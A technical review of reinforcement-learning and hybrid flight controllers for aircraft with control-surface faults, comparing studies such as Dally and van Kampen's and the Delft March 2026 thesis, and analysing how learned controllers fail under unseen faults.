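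When the ailerons could move only 1 degree either way, the evolved policy's error was 45% lower than TD3's, the largest gain. The evolved policy flew gently enough that its commands stayed within 1 degree anyway, so it tracked roll and sideslip as accurately as on the healthy aircraft. The TD3 policy used large, rapid deflections and ran into the limit. Gentle control is an advantage, but this test doesn't show that the evolved policy could manage if a manoeuvre or a gust needed more than 1 degree.

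Evolution rewarded tracking on a healthy aircraft, so any tolerance of faults was a by-product. The method relies on a varied population containing a policy that happens to cope, but someone still has to pick that policy before the fault is known. Gavra and van Kampen refer to a champion "for each case", which may mean that they picked a different winner for each fault, and that would not be a strictly fixed policy. The population of 50 also trained on five million steps and TD3 on one million, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of evolution from the benefit of more data. At the rate they report, the longer training takes about 17 hours on an eight-core computer. Normal tracking did not get worse, and the commands became much smoother.

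Zongo and Li, in *Towards Intelligent Fault-Tolerant Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, ran nearly the same tests and found that a single policy could track better than a population. Like Marquis and colleagues, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. When the elevator lost 70% of its effect, the single PPO policy's tracking error rose from 2.19% to 2.84%. An evolved policy's error rose from 5.35% to 10.81%, though its commands were gentler. The jammed rudder remained difficult for all the policies.

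Error percentages from these papers are hard to compare. Dally and van Kampen averaged the errors in altitude, roll and sideslip, and measured sideslip against a range of 5 degrees either way. Gavra and van Kampen used pitch instead of altitude, and a range of 1 degree for sideslip. The same sideslip error counts five times as much in Gavra and van Kampen's figures, which matters most with a jammed rudder.

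### Giving the policy the fault as an input

The controller in the aileron example lost performance because it used one gain for every value of k. Given k, it could use the correct gain, 1/k, every time. A parameter-conditioned policy applies this principle by taking a description of the aircraft's condition as input, along with the usual measurements. Its parameters stay fixed, but its behaviour changes with the description. In principle, the healthy aircraft then loses no performance. However, this approach makes the demanding assumption that the description can represent the fault and that something on board can measure it.

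Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used six numbers, two each for the left aileron, right aileron and rudder. One number records whether the surface is stuck and the other its angle. The simplest of their policies takes these as six extra inputs. The others pass them to a hypernetwork, a small network that adjusts the main one. In a method called FiLM, it rescales and shifts the signal in each hidden unit:

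output = tanh( scale × (W·h + b) + shift )

where h is the signal from the previous layer and W and b are the ordinary parameters. A method called LoRA adds a limited correction to W instead. Marquis and Farhood's reason for trying these is that data from different faults can pull the same parameters in opposite directions during training, and the policy ends up with a poor compromise.

They trained on surfaces stuck at the centre or at 25% or 50% of full deflection, in either direction. They left out larger angles because some would have made the path impossible to fly. Tests at angles in between caused no major problems. They then tested a fault they call flutter, in which the surface jumps to a new angle every 0.2 to 1 second for up to 10 seconds. No training episode had included flutter. With flutter in the rudder, the largest error in any of the flights was 160 metres for the policy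 with extra inputs, 27 metres for FiLM and 30 metres for LoRA. With a rudder stuck at one angle, the figures were 37, 21 and 22 metres.

All of these policies received the rudder's angle at every step, so knowing the fault was not enough, and how the network used the information made a large difference. The test with a fluttering rudder is better evidence of generalisation than another stuck angle would be, because the timing of the fault was new. But at any instant the rudder was still at a known angle, often one close to those in training. The six numbers can't describe a weak elevator or a damaged fin. The tests also didn't include a wrong reading, which is a serious omission because the controller depends on the reading.

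The design's performance also depended on the size of the LoRA correction. Marquis and Farhood tried several sizes, and larger ones generally handled flutter better, but one mid-range size gave an average largest error of more than 150 metres. They compared the best policy of each type, so a team that trained only once might get a worse result.

### New kinds of fault and weaker versions of the same aircraft

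Whether these results show that neural networks "generalise" to faults depends on how much the fault changes the control task. A conventional controller with integral action keeps adding deflection while an error remains, so it can compensate for a weakened control surface without information about the fault. If the ailerons lose 70% of their effect, it ends up deflecting them about 3.3 times as far (1/0.3).

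Dally and van Kampen's policy has a partial form of integral action built in. Its output is a change to the current command, so a steady output makes the deflection grow. Its fourfold elevator deflection after the tail damage was close to what simple feedback would do. Unlike true integral action, the policy can settle with an error remaining, as it did with the jammed rudder.

| Test | Difference from training | Could ordinary feedback absorb it? |
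|---|---|---|
| Ailerons at 30% effectiveness (Dally and van Kampen) | Same response, but weaker | Largely, by deflecting further |
| Aileron travel cut to 1 degree (Gavra and van Kampen) | Less travel | Yes, in gentle manoeuvres |
| One rotor at 40% thrust (*MAVEN*) | Slightly beyond the trained range | Probably in a hover, less surely in fast turns |
| Cargo slides backwards (Dally and van Kampen) | Less stable in pitch | Only while enough stability remains |
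| Rudder jammed at 15 degrees (Dally and van Kampen) | One control gone and a constant sideways push | In part, using the ailerons |
| Rudder flutter (Marquis and Farhood) | Known fault with new timing | Uncertain, because the push keeps changing |

The judgements in the last column are engineering estimates that the studies did not test, but they fit the pattern of the results. Fixed policies did well when a surface became weaker but still responded in its normal direction. The jammed rudder was a new kind of fault for policies trained on a healthy aircraft, and it caused trouble in several studies. The aircraft often stayed in the air, which is valuable, but flying with a 15-degree roll error is far from meeting EASA's list of manoeuvres.

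Some work on fault-tolerant control tests a policy only on the fault it was trained on. In *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025) trained a policy to hover a simulated quadcopter that had lost one propeller, then tested it with the same propeller missing. The policy commanded only the three working rotors, and Habib and colleagues redrew the model's axes to suit them. After more than 130,000 episodes, the drone could hover for about 170 seconds, the full length of an episode. Tests with different starting speeds and angles showed some tolerance of new situations.

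This is a sensible way to prepare for a fault on the list, but it gives almost no evidence about other faults. Even for the listed fault, the aircraft would need a way to detect the loss and switch to the right policy.

### Comparison with conventional controllers

A conventional controller might survive the same faults as a learned policy, so researchers need to test both on the same faults to show that learning helps. Marquis and colleagues compared a learned policy with a conventional design, a set of model-based controllers that switched between parts of the path. After 1,000 rounds of adversarial training, the policy's average path error was 2.29 metres under random disturbances, against 4.98 for the conventional design. Under adversarial disturbances, the errors were 2.77 and 5.96 metres. The policy clearly did better in this simulation, but Marquis and colleagues warn that the result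 depends on their particular designs and tuning. The test also altered the aerodynamics but left every control surface working.

The studies of component faults don't compare their policies with conventional fault-tolerant controllers. Gavra and van Kampen compared theirs with TD3, and Zongo and Li compared theirs with other learned controllers. Marquis and Farhood deliberately left out conventional designs because they wanted to know how best to give a network information about a fault. Habib and colleagues left the comparison to future work, although their survey lists a conventional controller from 2011 that kept a quadcopter flying for 300 seconds after it lost a propeller.

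A conventional controller used as a baseline must be tuned properly. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) identifies three ways quadcopter studies can favour the learned controller: the two controllers may be optimised for different objectives, have different task data available for tuning, or receive different information about the path ahead. A fair test of fault tolerance would also give both controllers the same information about the fault. If researchers keep the best of 27 training runs, they should search for good gains for the conventional controller with comparable effort.

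Dally and van Kampen compare their results with published figures for older learning controllers. One of those controllers had a roll error of up to 50 degrees with a stuck rudder, but its aircraft had also lost thrust on one side, which may have helped or hindered it. They conclude that their policy achieves robustness that model-based controllers cannot, but they did not test a model-based controller on any of the six faults.

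## Adapting the controller after a fault occurs

A fixed policy flies a damaged aircraft using what it learned from other versions of that aircraft, while online adaptation lets the controller learn from the damaged aircraft itself. In principle, this could work for a fault that nobody listed, because the measurements reflect the fault's actual effects. But the controller may have only seconds to learn, and engineers can't test the adapted controller in advance. Other designs change the controller less and get part of the benefit.

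### Learning a local model in flight

An incremental model is a local linear model of the aircraft that software re-estimates in flight from small changes in state and control. It has one equation:

Δx(next) = F · Δx + G · Δu

Here Δx is the change in the aircraft's motion over the last time step, Δu is the change in the commands, and Δx(next) is the change in motion over the following step. F describes how one change in motion leads to the next, and G holds the control effectiveness. They play the same role as A and B in the equations of motion, but nobody has to supply them. Working with changes also cancels any constant push, such as that from a jammed rudder, so the jam shows up only as a rudder column in G that falls to zero.

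Teirlinck and van Kampen (2024), in *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning*, estimate F and G by recursive least squares, which corrects the model after every step. Write Θ for F and G side by side, and X for Δx and Δu stacked in one column. The update is then

ε = Δx(next) − Θ · X

Θ(new) = Θ + ε · XᵀP / (φ + XᵀPX)

P(new) = [ P − P X XᵀP / (φ + XᵀPX) ] / φ

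The prediction error ε is the difference between the measured change and the predicted one. P measures how uncertain the estimates are, and a large P makes the corrections large. Teirlinck and van Kampen start F and G at zero and P at 100 million, because the software has no information about the aircraft yet.

The forgetting factor φ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old measurements lose weight. At φ = 1, they keep their full weight. Suppose the elevator loses 70% of its effectiveness after a minute of healthy flight, and the surface moves by similar amounts throughout. With φ = 1, the estimated effectiveness one second after the fault would still be about 99% of the healthy value, because there are only 100 new measurements against 6,000 old ones. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia uses φ = 0.98, which cuts the weight of a measurement to 13% after one second. The estimate would then be down to 39%,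 fairly close to the true 30%. A lower φ also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

A covariance reset handles sudden changes faster. When ε exceeds a threshold, the software returns P to its large starting value, so the next few measurements almost entirely determine the new estimate. The threshold is as hard to set as the one in conventional fault detection.

The Delft researchers use the model in an algorithm called incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP). Its critic estimates λ, which is how much the total future reward would change with a small change in each quantity in the state. The policy, or actor, then changes by

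change in parameters = step size × [ ∂r/∂x + γλ ] · G · ∂a/∂θ

If the nose is too low, the term in brackets shows that raising it would increase the reward. G shows which elevator movement raises the nose, and ∂a/∂θ shows which parameters θ to change to get that movement. Soft actor-critic has to find good deflections by trying a great many, whereas IDHP calculates the direction of improvement and so needs far fewer measurements. However, IDHP depends on G having the right signs, and it gives weight only to rewards in the near future. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia set the discount factor γ to 0.6, so at 100 steps a second, a reward a tenth of a second away counts for 0.6% of an immediate one.

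Engineers can also use an incremental model without reinforcement learning. A conventional method called incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion solves directly for the change in commands that should produce the desired acceleration:

Δu = G⁻¹ · (desired acceleration − measured acceleration)

with G here in units of acceleration. Conventional designs have achieved a great deal on damaged quadcopters. As Sohège, Quiñones-Grueiro and Provan, in *Unknown Fault Tolerant Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, Mueller and D'Andrea showed in 2014 that a quadcopter can stay in flight after losing one or more rotors completely. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia cites an incremental controller that Sun and colleagues designed in 2020 for a quadcopter with two opposing rotors gone. Both teams had analysed the failure in advance, so their results say little about unlisted faults. But they set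 a high standard for learned controllers to beat.

### The excitation dilemma

The controller has to move a surface to learn what it now does. Ordinary control movements may not be enough, because they follow the aircraft's motion too closely. For example, suppose the aircraft has a single state variable, and each change in it equals F times the previous change plus G times the change in command. Suppose also that the controller always changes the command by −0.4 times the previous change in state. If F is 0.9 and G is 0.5, each change in state is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times the one before. A dead surface with F = 0.7 and G = 0 would give exactly the same motion, and so would a reversed surface with F = 0.5 and G = −0.5, so no amount of such data can distinguish the three cases.

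Very steady flight causes a different problem. X stays close to zero, so the update does almost nothing except divide P by φ at every step. With φ = 0.98, P grows about 7.5-fold each second, and the software soon treats a little sensor noise as strong evidence.

Designers therefore add deliberate movement, called excitation. Teirlinck and van Kampen report that earlier IDHP controllers added a decaying sine wave to the commands. Their own controller instead followed sine-wave targets in pitch, roll and sideslip for 60 seconds on a healthy simulated aircraft. F and G settled after about 8 seconds and the critic after about 30. The aircraft strayed from its targets for roughly the first 20 seconds.

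A damaged aircraft may not have that long. EASA's rule on jams covers an aileron stuck at a deflection that would sustain a roll rate of 12 degrees a second. If nothing opposed that roll, the aircraft would pass the 90-degree bank limit within 8 seconds.

A faulty aircraft also has less control to spare for experiments. The illustrative aircraft from the section on requirements has its rudder jammed at 15 degrees and has lost half its aileron effectiveness. Holding the wings level leaves it only 3.3 degrees of aileron travel in one direction, and a test movement of that size would use all of it. Smaller movements are safer but less informative. If the surface has half its effect and the controller moves it half as far, the response is a quarter of the size, and the estimator needs 16 times as many measurements to reach the same relative accuracy.

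The dilemma has no general solution, but the controller can learn from manoeuvres the flight requires anyway, or rely on something else to keep the aircraft stable while it learns.

### Adapting the last layer of a frozen policy

Hybrid controllers rely on a frozen policy, to which the designers add a small number of trainable parameters. In Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's version, the commands are

u = tanh( W · π(s) )

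where π(s) is the output of the frozen policy in state s and IDHP adjusts W in flight. With three commands going in and three coming out, W holds only nine numbers. Three of them scale the commands, so IDHP can compensate for a weak elevator by raising one number. The other six mix the commands. After a rudder jam, for example, the ailerons can respond to the frozen policy's rudder command. However, W can only rescale and mix what the frozen policy produces. It can't add a response to something the policy ignores.

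Teirlinck and van Kampen put trainable layers after each hidden layer of the frozen network. These layers start as identity matrices, which pass signals through unchanged, so the hybrid begins by flying exactly like the frozen policy. They tested it on a simulated Citation with an altitude task similar to Dally and van Kampen's. When the elevator lost 70% of its effect, the frozen policy's error was 7.99% and the hybrid's was 2.53%. When the ailerons lost 90%, the errors were 3.28% and 2.46%. The aileron result is weak evidence of adaptation to the fault, much weaker than the elevator result, because the hybrid reduced the error almost as much on the healthy aircraft, from 2.77% to 2.03%.

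When Teirlinck and van Kampen repeated the 60-second online training exercise 50 times with different random starting values for the critic, only 36 runs (72%) both converged and kept the controls reasonably smooth. Smaller starting values raised the success rate to 100%, and larger ones cut it to 48%. Teirlinck and van Kampen propose that the controller could return to the frozen policy and start again if learning fails. That would work only if the frozen policy can still fly the damaged aircraft and an onboard system detects in time that learning has failed.

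Rapid oscillations from sensor noise also made the estimates of F and G inconsistent, so Teirlinck and van Kampen had to filter the signals used for learning. With the filter, realistic noise did not increase the tracking error, but the hybrid's controls oscillated more.

### The Delft comparison of March 2026

Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's thesis compares fixed, online and hybrid controllers on the same faults. The simulated Citation II starts at 2,000 metres and 90 metres a second and follows changing pitch, roll and sideslip targets for 30 seconds. The controllers move the elevator, ailerons and rudder but not the throttles. The nine faults are:

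- a rudder jammed at −15 degrees;
- ailerons at 10% effectiveness;
- ailerons limited to 5 degrees either way;
- an elevator at 30% effectiveness;
- an elevator at 10% effectiveness;
- an elevator limited to 2.5 degrees either way;
- a reversed elevator;
- a horizontal tail at 70% effectiveness;
- icing.

An additional test moves the centre of gravity back by 0.25 metres. Each experiment used eight seeds.

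All three fixed policies were trained without faults. The first used soft actor-critic. The second used a distributional version, whose critic estimates 32 points on the range of possible future rewards instead of only the average. The third used an uncertainty-aware version, which rates each action by Q + μσ, where Q is the average of the possible future rewards and σ is their spread. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia reduced μ from 1 to 0 during training, so the policy at first favoured actions with uncertain results. Each fixed policy also served as the frozen part of a hybrid.

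IDHP alone could not stabilise the aircraft's attitude, even without a fault. It followed the general shape of the pitch and roll targets but oscillated heavily. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia notes that IDHP is better suited to controlling rotation rates, because attitude responds more slowly and couples the axes more strongly.

The table gives the total nMAE of each fixed policy, followed by that of its hybrid.

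| Condition | Soft actor-critic | Distributional | Uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 6.3% → 2.2% | 9.4% → 4.0% | 8.3% → 2.6% |
| Elevator limited to ±2.5° | 8.6% → 6.8% | 10.9% → 7.3% | 9.7% → 6.0% |
| Rudder jammed at −15° | 71.8% → 35.7% | 299.6% → 24.7% | 67.1% → 28.7% |
| Tail at 70% effectiveness | 8.7% → 3.4% | 13.0% → 5.7% | 12.0% → 4.1% |
| Icing | 6.8% → 2.5% | 9.6% → 4.4% | 8.9% → 2.9% |

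The jammed-rudder case gives the clearest evidence for online adaptation. The distributional hybrid reduced pitch error to 6.0% and roll error to 3.0%, close to its errors without a fault. Its sideslip error was 65%, nearly nine-tenths of the total. None of the hybrids could restore sideslip control because the rudder, which normally provides it, was jammed. The distributional policy was by far the worst of the three fixed policies, so a policy's performance on its own is a poor guide to how well it will work in a hybrid.

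In the milder cases, much of the hybrids' advantage comes from their better tracking on the healthy aircraft, so the increase in error after a fault is a fairer measure. When the tail lost 30% of its effectiveness, the uncertainty-aware policy's error rose by 3.7 points and its hybrid's by only 1.5. With the elevator limited to 2.5 degrees, the hybrid's error rose by 3.4 points and the fixed policy's by 1.4. The hybrid's total error was still lower, but adaptation could not restore the elevator's lost travel.

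With the elevator at 10% effectiveness, only the uncertainty-aware hybrid improved on the fixed policies. The distributional hybrid diverged soon after the fault, and the soft actor-critic hybrid tracked less accurately than its fixed policy. With icing, the hybrids kept attitude errors low, but the aircraft steadily lost speed and height, which the nMAE did not measure. The hybrids could not control thrust, and thirty seconds was too short to show where these losses would lead. The aileron limit was a weak test because the commands stayed within about 2.5 degrees and never reached it.

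The reversed elevator was the hardest case to control. While tuning the uncertainty-aware hybrid, Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia tried ten settings for the weights on pitch, roll and sideslip errors. Five could not follow the targets with the elevator reversed, and neither could the fixed policy. The thesis uses one of the other five, which kept control but with large errors. Its average error over all the scenarios was 26.2%. Three settings that differed from it only in the sideslip weight averaged about 7%, but those averages excluded the reversed elevator. If the chosen setting did equally well in the other scenarios, its error with the reversed elevator was roughly 220%, which is more than twice the reference range and far too large for a safe approach.

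This tuning also weakens the test. The frozen policies had never trained on the faults, but Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia used those same faults to choose the hybrids' settings, partly because the best settings for healthy flight did worse with faults. Designers could not tune a controller this way for a fault they had not listed in advance. The final controllers also had little margin in their learning rates, which were 0.05 for the actor and 0.1 for the critic. In the tuning runs for the distributional hybrid, failures rose sharply when either rate was higher.

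Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia recorded diverged runs separately, but the results tables list only tracking errors, so they don't show how often each controller failed. Even if they did, eight seeds would give only a rough failure rate, since eight successes out of eight would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 31%.

These figures are not comparable with Dally and van Kampen's or Teirlinck and van Kampen's, because in both of those studies an outer loop set the pitch target to follow an altitude, whereas in the thesis the controller receives pitch targets directly. The targets in the thesis also change constantly, which supplies excitation that an aircraft in steady cruise would lack. The thesis leaves wind, sensor noise and combined faults to future work, and it does not include a conventional controller. Adding incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion as a baseline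 would show how much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning and how much from re-estimating G.

### Inferring the fault from recent flight

A controller can adapt without changing any parameters if its input includes recent commands and the aircraft's responses to them. A healthy aircraft and one with weak ailerons may have the same attitude and rotation rates at a given moment, but over the last few seconds the weak ailerons needed larger deflections to produce the same roll. A network that receives this history can learn to respond differently to the two aircraft.

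*Transformer-Based Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Knowledge Distillation and In-Context Adaptation* (2024) applies the method to simulated fixed-wing drones. The controller is a transformer, a type of network that weighs the parts of a sequence against one another, and its input is a history of recent flight. A teacher policy first learns with full information about the aircraft, including details that a real drone could not measure. The transformer then learns to reproduce the teacher's commands from ordinary measurements. In these simulations, the transformer outperformed a standard flight control system.

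Standard systems commonly use PID controllers, which set each command from the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The comparison doesn't show how well a conventional controller designed for faults would have performed.

This method avoids the risk of a bad parameter update in flight, because all the learning takes place in simulation. It is a fixed policy in this report's terminology, and engineers can test the exact network that will fly on as many simulated faults as they like. But the network can be expected to interpret a history correctly only if its training included something similar. Recursive least squares does not have this limitation, because it fits F and G to whatever the aircraft does. The excitation dilemma also remains, because a history of steady flight contains little information about the ailerons. Just after a fault, most of the history still comes from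 before the fault.

### Estimating the fault and cancelling it

Another option is to estimate the fault and leave the controller unchanged. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) adds an unknown fault signal f to a linear model of a quadcopter. An observer, a program that runs the model alongside the aircraft, adjusts its estimate of f in proportion to the difference between predicted and actual measurements. The controller then subtracts the estimated fault from its commands, or from the measurements if a sensor is at fault. A policy trained without faults controls yaw, and PID controllers handle altitude, roll and pitch.

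Wafi proves a limit on the estimation error e after k steps, for a motor fault without other disturbances:

‖e(k)‖ ≤ M ρᵏ ‖e(0)‖ + M δ / (1 − ρ)

M and ρ depend on the observer's design, and ρ is below 1. δ is the most the fault can change in one step. The initial error dies away, and the limit on the remaining error is proportional to δ. For example, if M is 1 and ρ is 0.95, the final error is at most 20 times the largest change per step. A constant fault leaves no error. A similar limit applies to combined motor and sensor faults with bounded disturbances.

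Engineers can also check before flight whether the measurements are sufficient to identify the faults. A matrix built from the model must have full rank, which it doesn't if, for example, two faults would have identical effects on the measurements. This requirement means the observer can't estimate more fault signals than it has measurements. Wafi's quadcopter measures altitude and three angles, so its observer can estimate at most four fault signals.

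These guarantees cover a narrow range of faults. The proof requires f to change slowly, but if a surface jammed, the fault signal would be the difference between the stuck angle and the command, so it would change as fast as the commands do. Subtracting the estimate would not help either, because the surface no longer responds. The model is accurate only near a hover, and someone has to choose in advance where each fault signal enters it. The limit applies only to the estimate, and how well the aircraft tracks its targets depends on the rest of the controller.

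### Blending conventional controllers

A learned program can also supervise conventional controllers instead of replacing them. Sohège and colleagues gave a simulated quadcopter two PID controllers each for roll and pitch, one tuned to react aggressively and one smoothly. A policy chooses how to mix them:

command = w · (aggressive command) + (1 − w) · (smooth command), with w between 0 and 1

The proportional part of the aggressive controller is 12 times the error, and that of the smooth controller is 5 times the error. With a weight w of 0.25 on the aggressive controller, the proportional part of the blended controller is 6.75 times the error. The policy sets only two numbers, one w for roll and one for pitch. Its inputs are the roll and pitch angles, the position errors and the outputs of the PID controllers. Sohège and colleagues report that, with one rotor at half effectiveness, the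 blended controller followed its path more closely than one that switched between the same PID controllers.

The policy had trained on sudden losses of rotor effectiveness, so the test is not evidence about an unseen kind of fault. The fault was "unknown", as the paper's title puts it, only in the sense that the controller received no information about it.

The main attraction is that every command lies between those of the two PID controllers, however badly the policy chooses w. But the policy can't change the command when both controllers agree, or go outside their range if the damaged aircraft needs it to. The aircraft can also become unstable within that range, because two controllers that are each stable alone can cause growing oscillations if the mixture changes quickly, and after a fault both may be unstable. Sohège, Quiñones-Grueiro and Provan (2021), in *A Novel Hybrid Approach for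 Fault-Tolerant Control of UAVs*, address this with a stability proof for a learned supervisor. They tested the supervisor in simulation with rotor faults, wind and severe errors in measured position and attitude.

A related design adds a learned correction to the output of a PID controller. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Robust Supervisory Control of UAVs Under Disturbances* (2023) describes one that was trained on simulated faults and needed no separate fault detection. An added correction can produce commands that no PID controller would give, so it can deal with more faults, but its output is not limited in the same way. The paper also warns that many learning methods may be impractical because they take too long to compute or don't fit the inputs and outputs of existing flight software. Supervising existing controllers makes it easier to fit that software.

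### Speed, data and advance checks

| Method | Speed after a fault | Data needed | What engineers can check before flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning alone | Seconds for the model, longer for the critic | No examples of faults, but excitation in flight | The update rule and sample runs, not the policy that results |
| Frozen policy with a trainable layer | Frozen policy acts at once, and the layer adapts over seconds | Healthy simulation, and excitation in flight | The frozen policy, and any limits set on W |
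| Network with recent history | Improves as the history fills with faulty flight | Many simulated faults | The complete network, on simulated faults |
| Fault observer | Depends on ρ | A linear model and a choice of fault signals | The rank condition and the error limit |
| Blended controllers | The mixture can change at every step | Simulated faults and existing controllers | Each controller, and the range of commands |

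The methods that need no examples of faults are also the hardest to check in advance. A team that wants firm guarantees has to describe the possible faults beforehand, as it would for a conventional design. Hybrids are a reasonable compromise, because engineers can test the frozen policy thoroughly and limit how far W may move. But tight limits on W would also reduce the range of faults the hybrid can adapt to, and the Delft results don't show how tight the limits could be.

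After Flight 232 lost all three hydraulic systems, an online learner that commanded only the control surfaces would have correctly estimated that every entry in G was zero, and could have done nothing more. If it had also controlled the two working throttles, it could in principle have used the same incremental model to estimate how unequal thrust turned the aircraft, even if its designers had not foreseen the failure. The Delft hybrids would still fall short, because a jet engine takes seconds to respond and they learn almost entirely from rewards in the next tenth of a second. To learn to steer with thrust as the crew did, a controller would need to measure engine speed and learn from rewards much further ahead.

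## How learned controllers fail under unseen faults

Researchers have seen learned controllers lose a damaged aircraft, or come close to it, in several ways. Each leaves a sign in the recorded flight data, and most appear even in a single-axis model.

### An unstable aircraft with one control

Let x be the pitch error in degrees. Suppose the aircraft is unstable, so that an uncorrected error grows at a rate of 1 per second. An elevator deflection u has a control effect of 2, and k is the fraction of elevator effectiveness that remains:

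ẋ = 1·x + 2k·u

Suppose also that training on the healthy aircraft has produced a policy equivalent to u = −2x, a feedback gain of 2. Substituting it gives

ẋ = (1 − 4k)·x

The error dies away if the closed-loop rate, 1 − 4k, is negative and grows if it is positive.

| Remaining effectiveness | Closed-loop rate per second | What happens to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3 | Halves every 0.23 seconds |
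| 30% | −0.2 | Halves every 3.5 seconds |
| 10% | +0.6 | Doubles every 1.2 seconds |
| Reversed (k = −1) | +5 | Doubles every 0.14 seconds |

The boundary is at 25%, so a policy can pass a test at 30%, where the error shrinks, and still lose the aircraft at 10%. The time the error takes to halve is a better warning sign, because at 30% it is 15 times as long as on the healthy aircraft. For a linear controller, an engineer could find the boundary by extending a straight line through the error's decay rates at 100% and 30%. A neural network's gain varies from state to state, so two tests aren't enough to locate its boundary.

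At 10%, any gain above 5 would still stabilise the aircraft after small errors, and a gain of 10 gives a rate of −1. But on the healthy aircraft, a gain of 10 causes growing oscillations once the sensors, computer and actuator together add about 0.08 seconds of delay, while a gain of 2 can tolerate 0.34 seconds. Reversal is worse still. No fixed gain can handle both a normal and a reversed elevator, even if training includes both, because the normal one needs a gain above 0.5 and the reversed one needs a gain below −0.5.

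### Unfamiliar and ambiguous measurements

Training shapes a network's output only around the states it covers. Elsewhere the output depends on how the network extrapolates, so policies that fly alike on a healthy aircraft can behave very differently after a fault. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's three fixed policies had broadly similar errors on the healthy Citation, but after the rudder jammed, the roll error was 33% for the uncertainty-aware policy, 93% for soft actor-critic and 560% for the distributional policy. A measurement, or a combination of measurements, outside the range recorded in training is a sign that the network is extrapolating. For example, Dally and van Kampen always set the sideslip target to zero in training, so their policy's training probably included little or no sustained flight with a large sideslip.

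A policy can also fail on familiar measurements if two different conditions produce the same inputs but need different actions. Dally and van Kampen's policy receives the pitch error but not the pitch angle. The healthy aircraft needed a strongly nose-down elevator mainly in steep dives. When the cargo slid backwards, the aircraft needed that deflection in ordinary flight too. Dally and van Kampen think the policy had probably associated the deflection with diving, and so did not hold enough of it. The nose stayed above its target, and the aircraft ended up too high in the descent. In the data, this fault appears as a constant error together with a deflection unusual for the manoeuvre.

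Identical inputs can require opposite actions. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's fixed policies receive only the three rotation rates and the three tracking errors, not airspeed or angle of attack. When the nose is below its target, a healthy aircraft should pitch up, but an iced aircraft close to the stall may give the same six numbers and need to pitch down. More training can't teach the policies to distinguish these cases, so the designers would have to add another measurement or a history of recent flight to the inputs.

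### Reversed and dead controls

With a reversed surface, each correction adds to the error, and the larger error produces a larger correction. In the data, the aircraft accelerates in the opposite direction to the one commanded. There is very little time to react. In the single-axis example, a 1-degree error grows past 30 degrees after five doublings, which take about 0.7 seconds.

An online model can in principle identify the reversal. With the forgetting factor of 0.98 used in the Delft thesis, and surface movements of similar size before and after the fault, the estimated control effectiveness would change sign after about a third of a second. By then the error in the example would be more than five times as large, and the policy would still have to reverse its response. This delay may help explain why the hybrids that kept control with a reversed elevator had large errors.

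A jammed control surface causes a slower failure. After the rudder jammed, Dally and van Kampen's policy kept commanding it in the opposite direction, with no effect. The policy receives its own rudder command as an input but not the rudder's actual position, so it has no direct evidence of the jam. The clearest sign of a jam is a command that changes while the measured position, or the aircraft's response, does not.

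This policy adds a small change to its command at every step, so it can move the command from the centre to the limit in about a second. If the surface then came free, it would swing to a large deflection that the aircraft no longer needed. Engineers call this windup, and it also affects conventional controllers that sum the error over time.

A policy trained on a fault doesn't necessarily learn the limits that fault imposes. Dally and van Kampen retrained a policy with the elevator restricted to 2.5 degrees either way, and under that same fault it still commanded deflections outside the range for more than 10 seconds.

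### Steady errors and oscillating commands

A constant push, such as the one from a jammed rudder, moves the point at which the aircraft settles. If the push in the single-axis example would change the pitch by d degrees a second, the remaining error is

x = d / (4k − 1)

With d = 1, the error is a third of a degree on the healthy aircraft and 5 degrees at 30% effectiveness. The 15-degree roll error with the jammed rudder is a documented case of a steady offset. Such an offset shows up as an error whose average stays away from zero while the commands hardly change. Dally and van Kampen's policy had smaller offsets even without a fault. In a steep turn, it stopped 7.5 degrees short of a 70-degree bank target, a compromise between bank error and pitch error.

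The aircraft oscillates when the controller corrects too strongly or too late. A control surface that can move at only 26 degrees a second takes more than three-quarters of a second to travel 20 degrees, and by then the aircraft may need the opposite deflection. In the data, the commands then swing back and forth at a regular frequency, often with the surfaces moving at their maximum speed.

A controller can score well on tracking even when its commands make the control surfaces oscillate. In the Delft comparison, the hybrid based on soft actor-critic tracked best after the tail damage, but it moved all three surfaces in large, rapid oscillations throughout the 30 seconds. On a real aircraft, that could wear out the actuators or shake the structure.

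Designers can penalise abrupt commands during training, but this reduces accuracy. In Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's tuning runs, the distributional policy's error rose from 6.8% with no penalty to 17.1% with a fairly mild one.

### Online models with the wrong sign

A controller that learns in flight can make a healthy aircraft behave as though its elevator were reversed. This happens when its incremental model assigns the wrong sign to the elevator's effect, so the update moves the policy towards the wrong deflections. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, list such inverted model parameters among the failures in flights of a real Citation.

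The estimated control effectiveness can drift or cross zero when the aircraft has not changed, sometimes without a large prediction error. The usual cause is too little excitation.

A related problem is that an adaptive controller may wrongly adjust its parameters in response to an error that occurs because a control surface has reached its limit. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) changes the adaptation rule of a conventional controller to allow for such limits, and guarantees that the aircraft's motion stays bounded.

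### Good tracking with little control left

Feedback can hide a fault by commanding larger control deflections. After the 70% loss of aileron effectiveness, Dally and van Kampen's policy deflected the ailerons so much further that the roll rate fell by at most 6%. Someone watching only the roll angle would hardly notice the fault, but it would be obvious at once from the ratio of command to response or from the remaining aileron travel.

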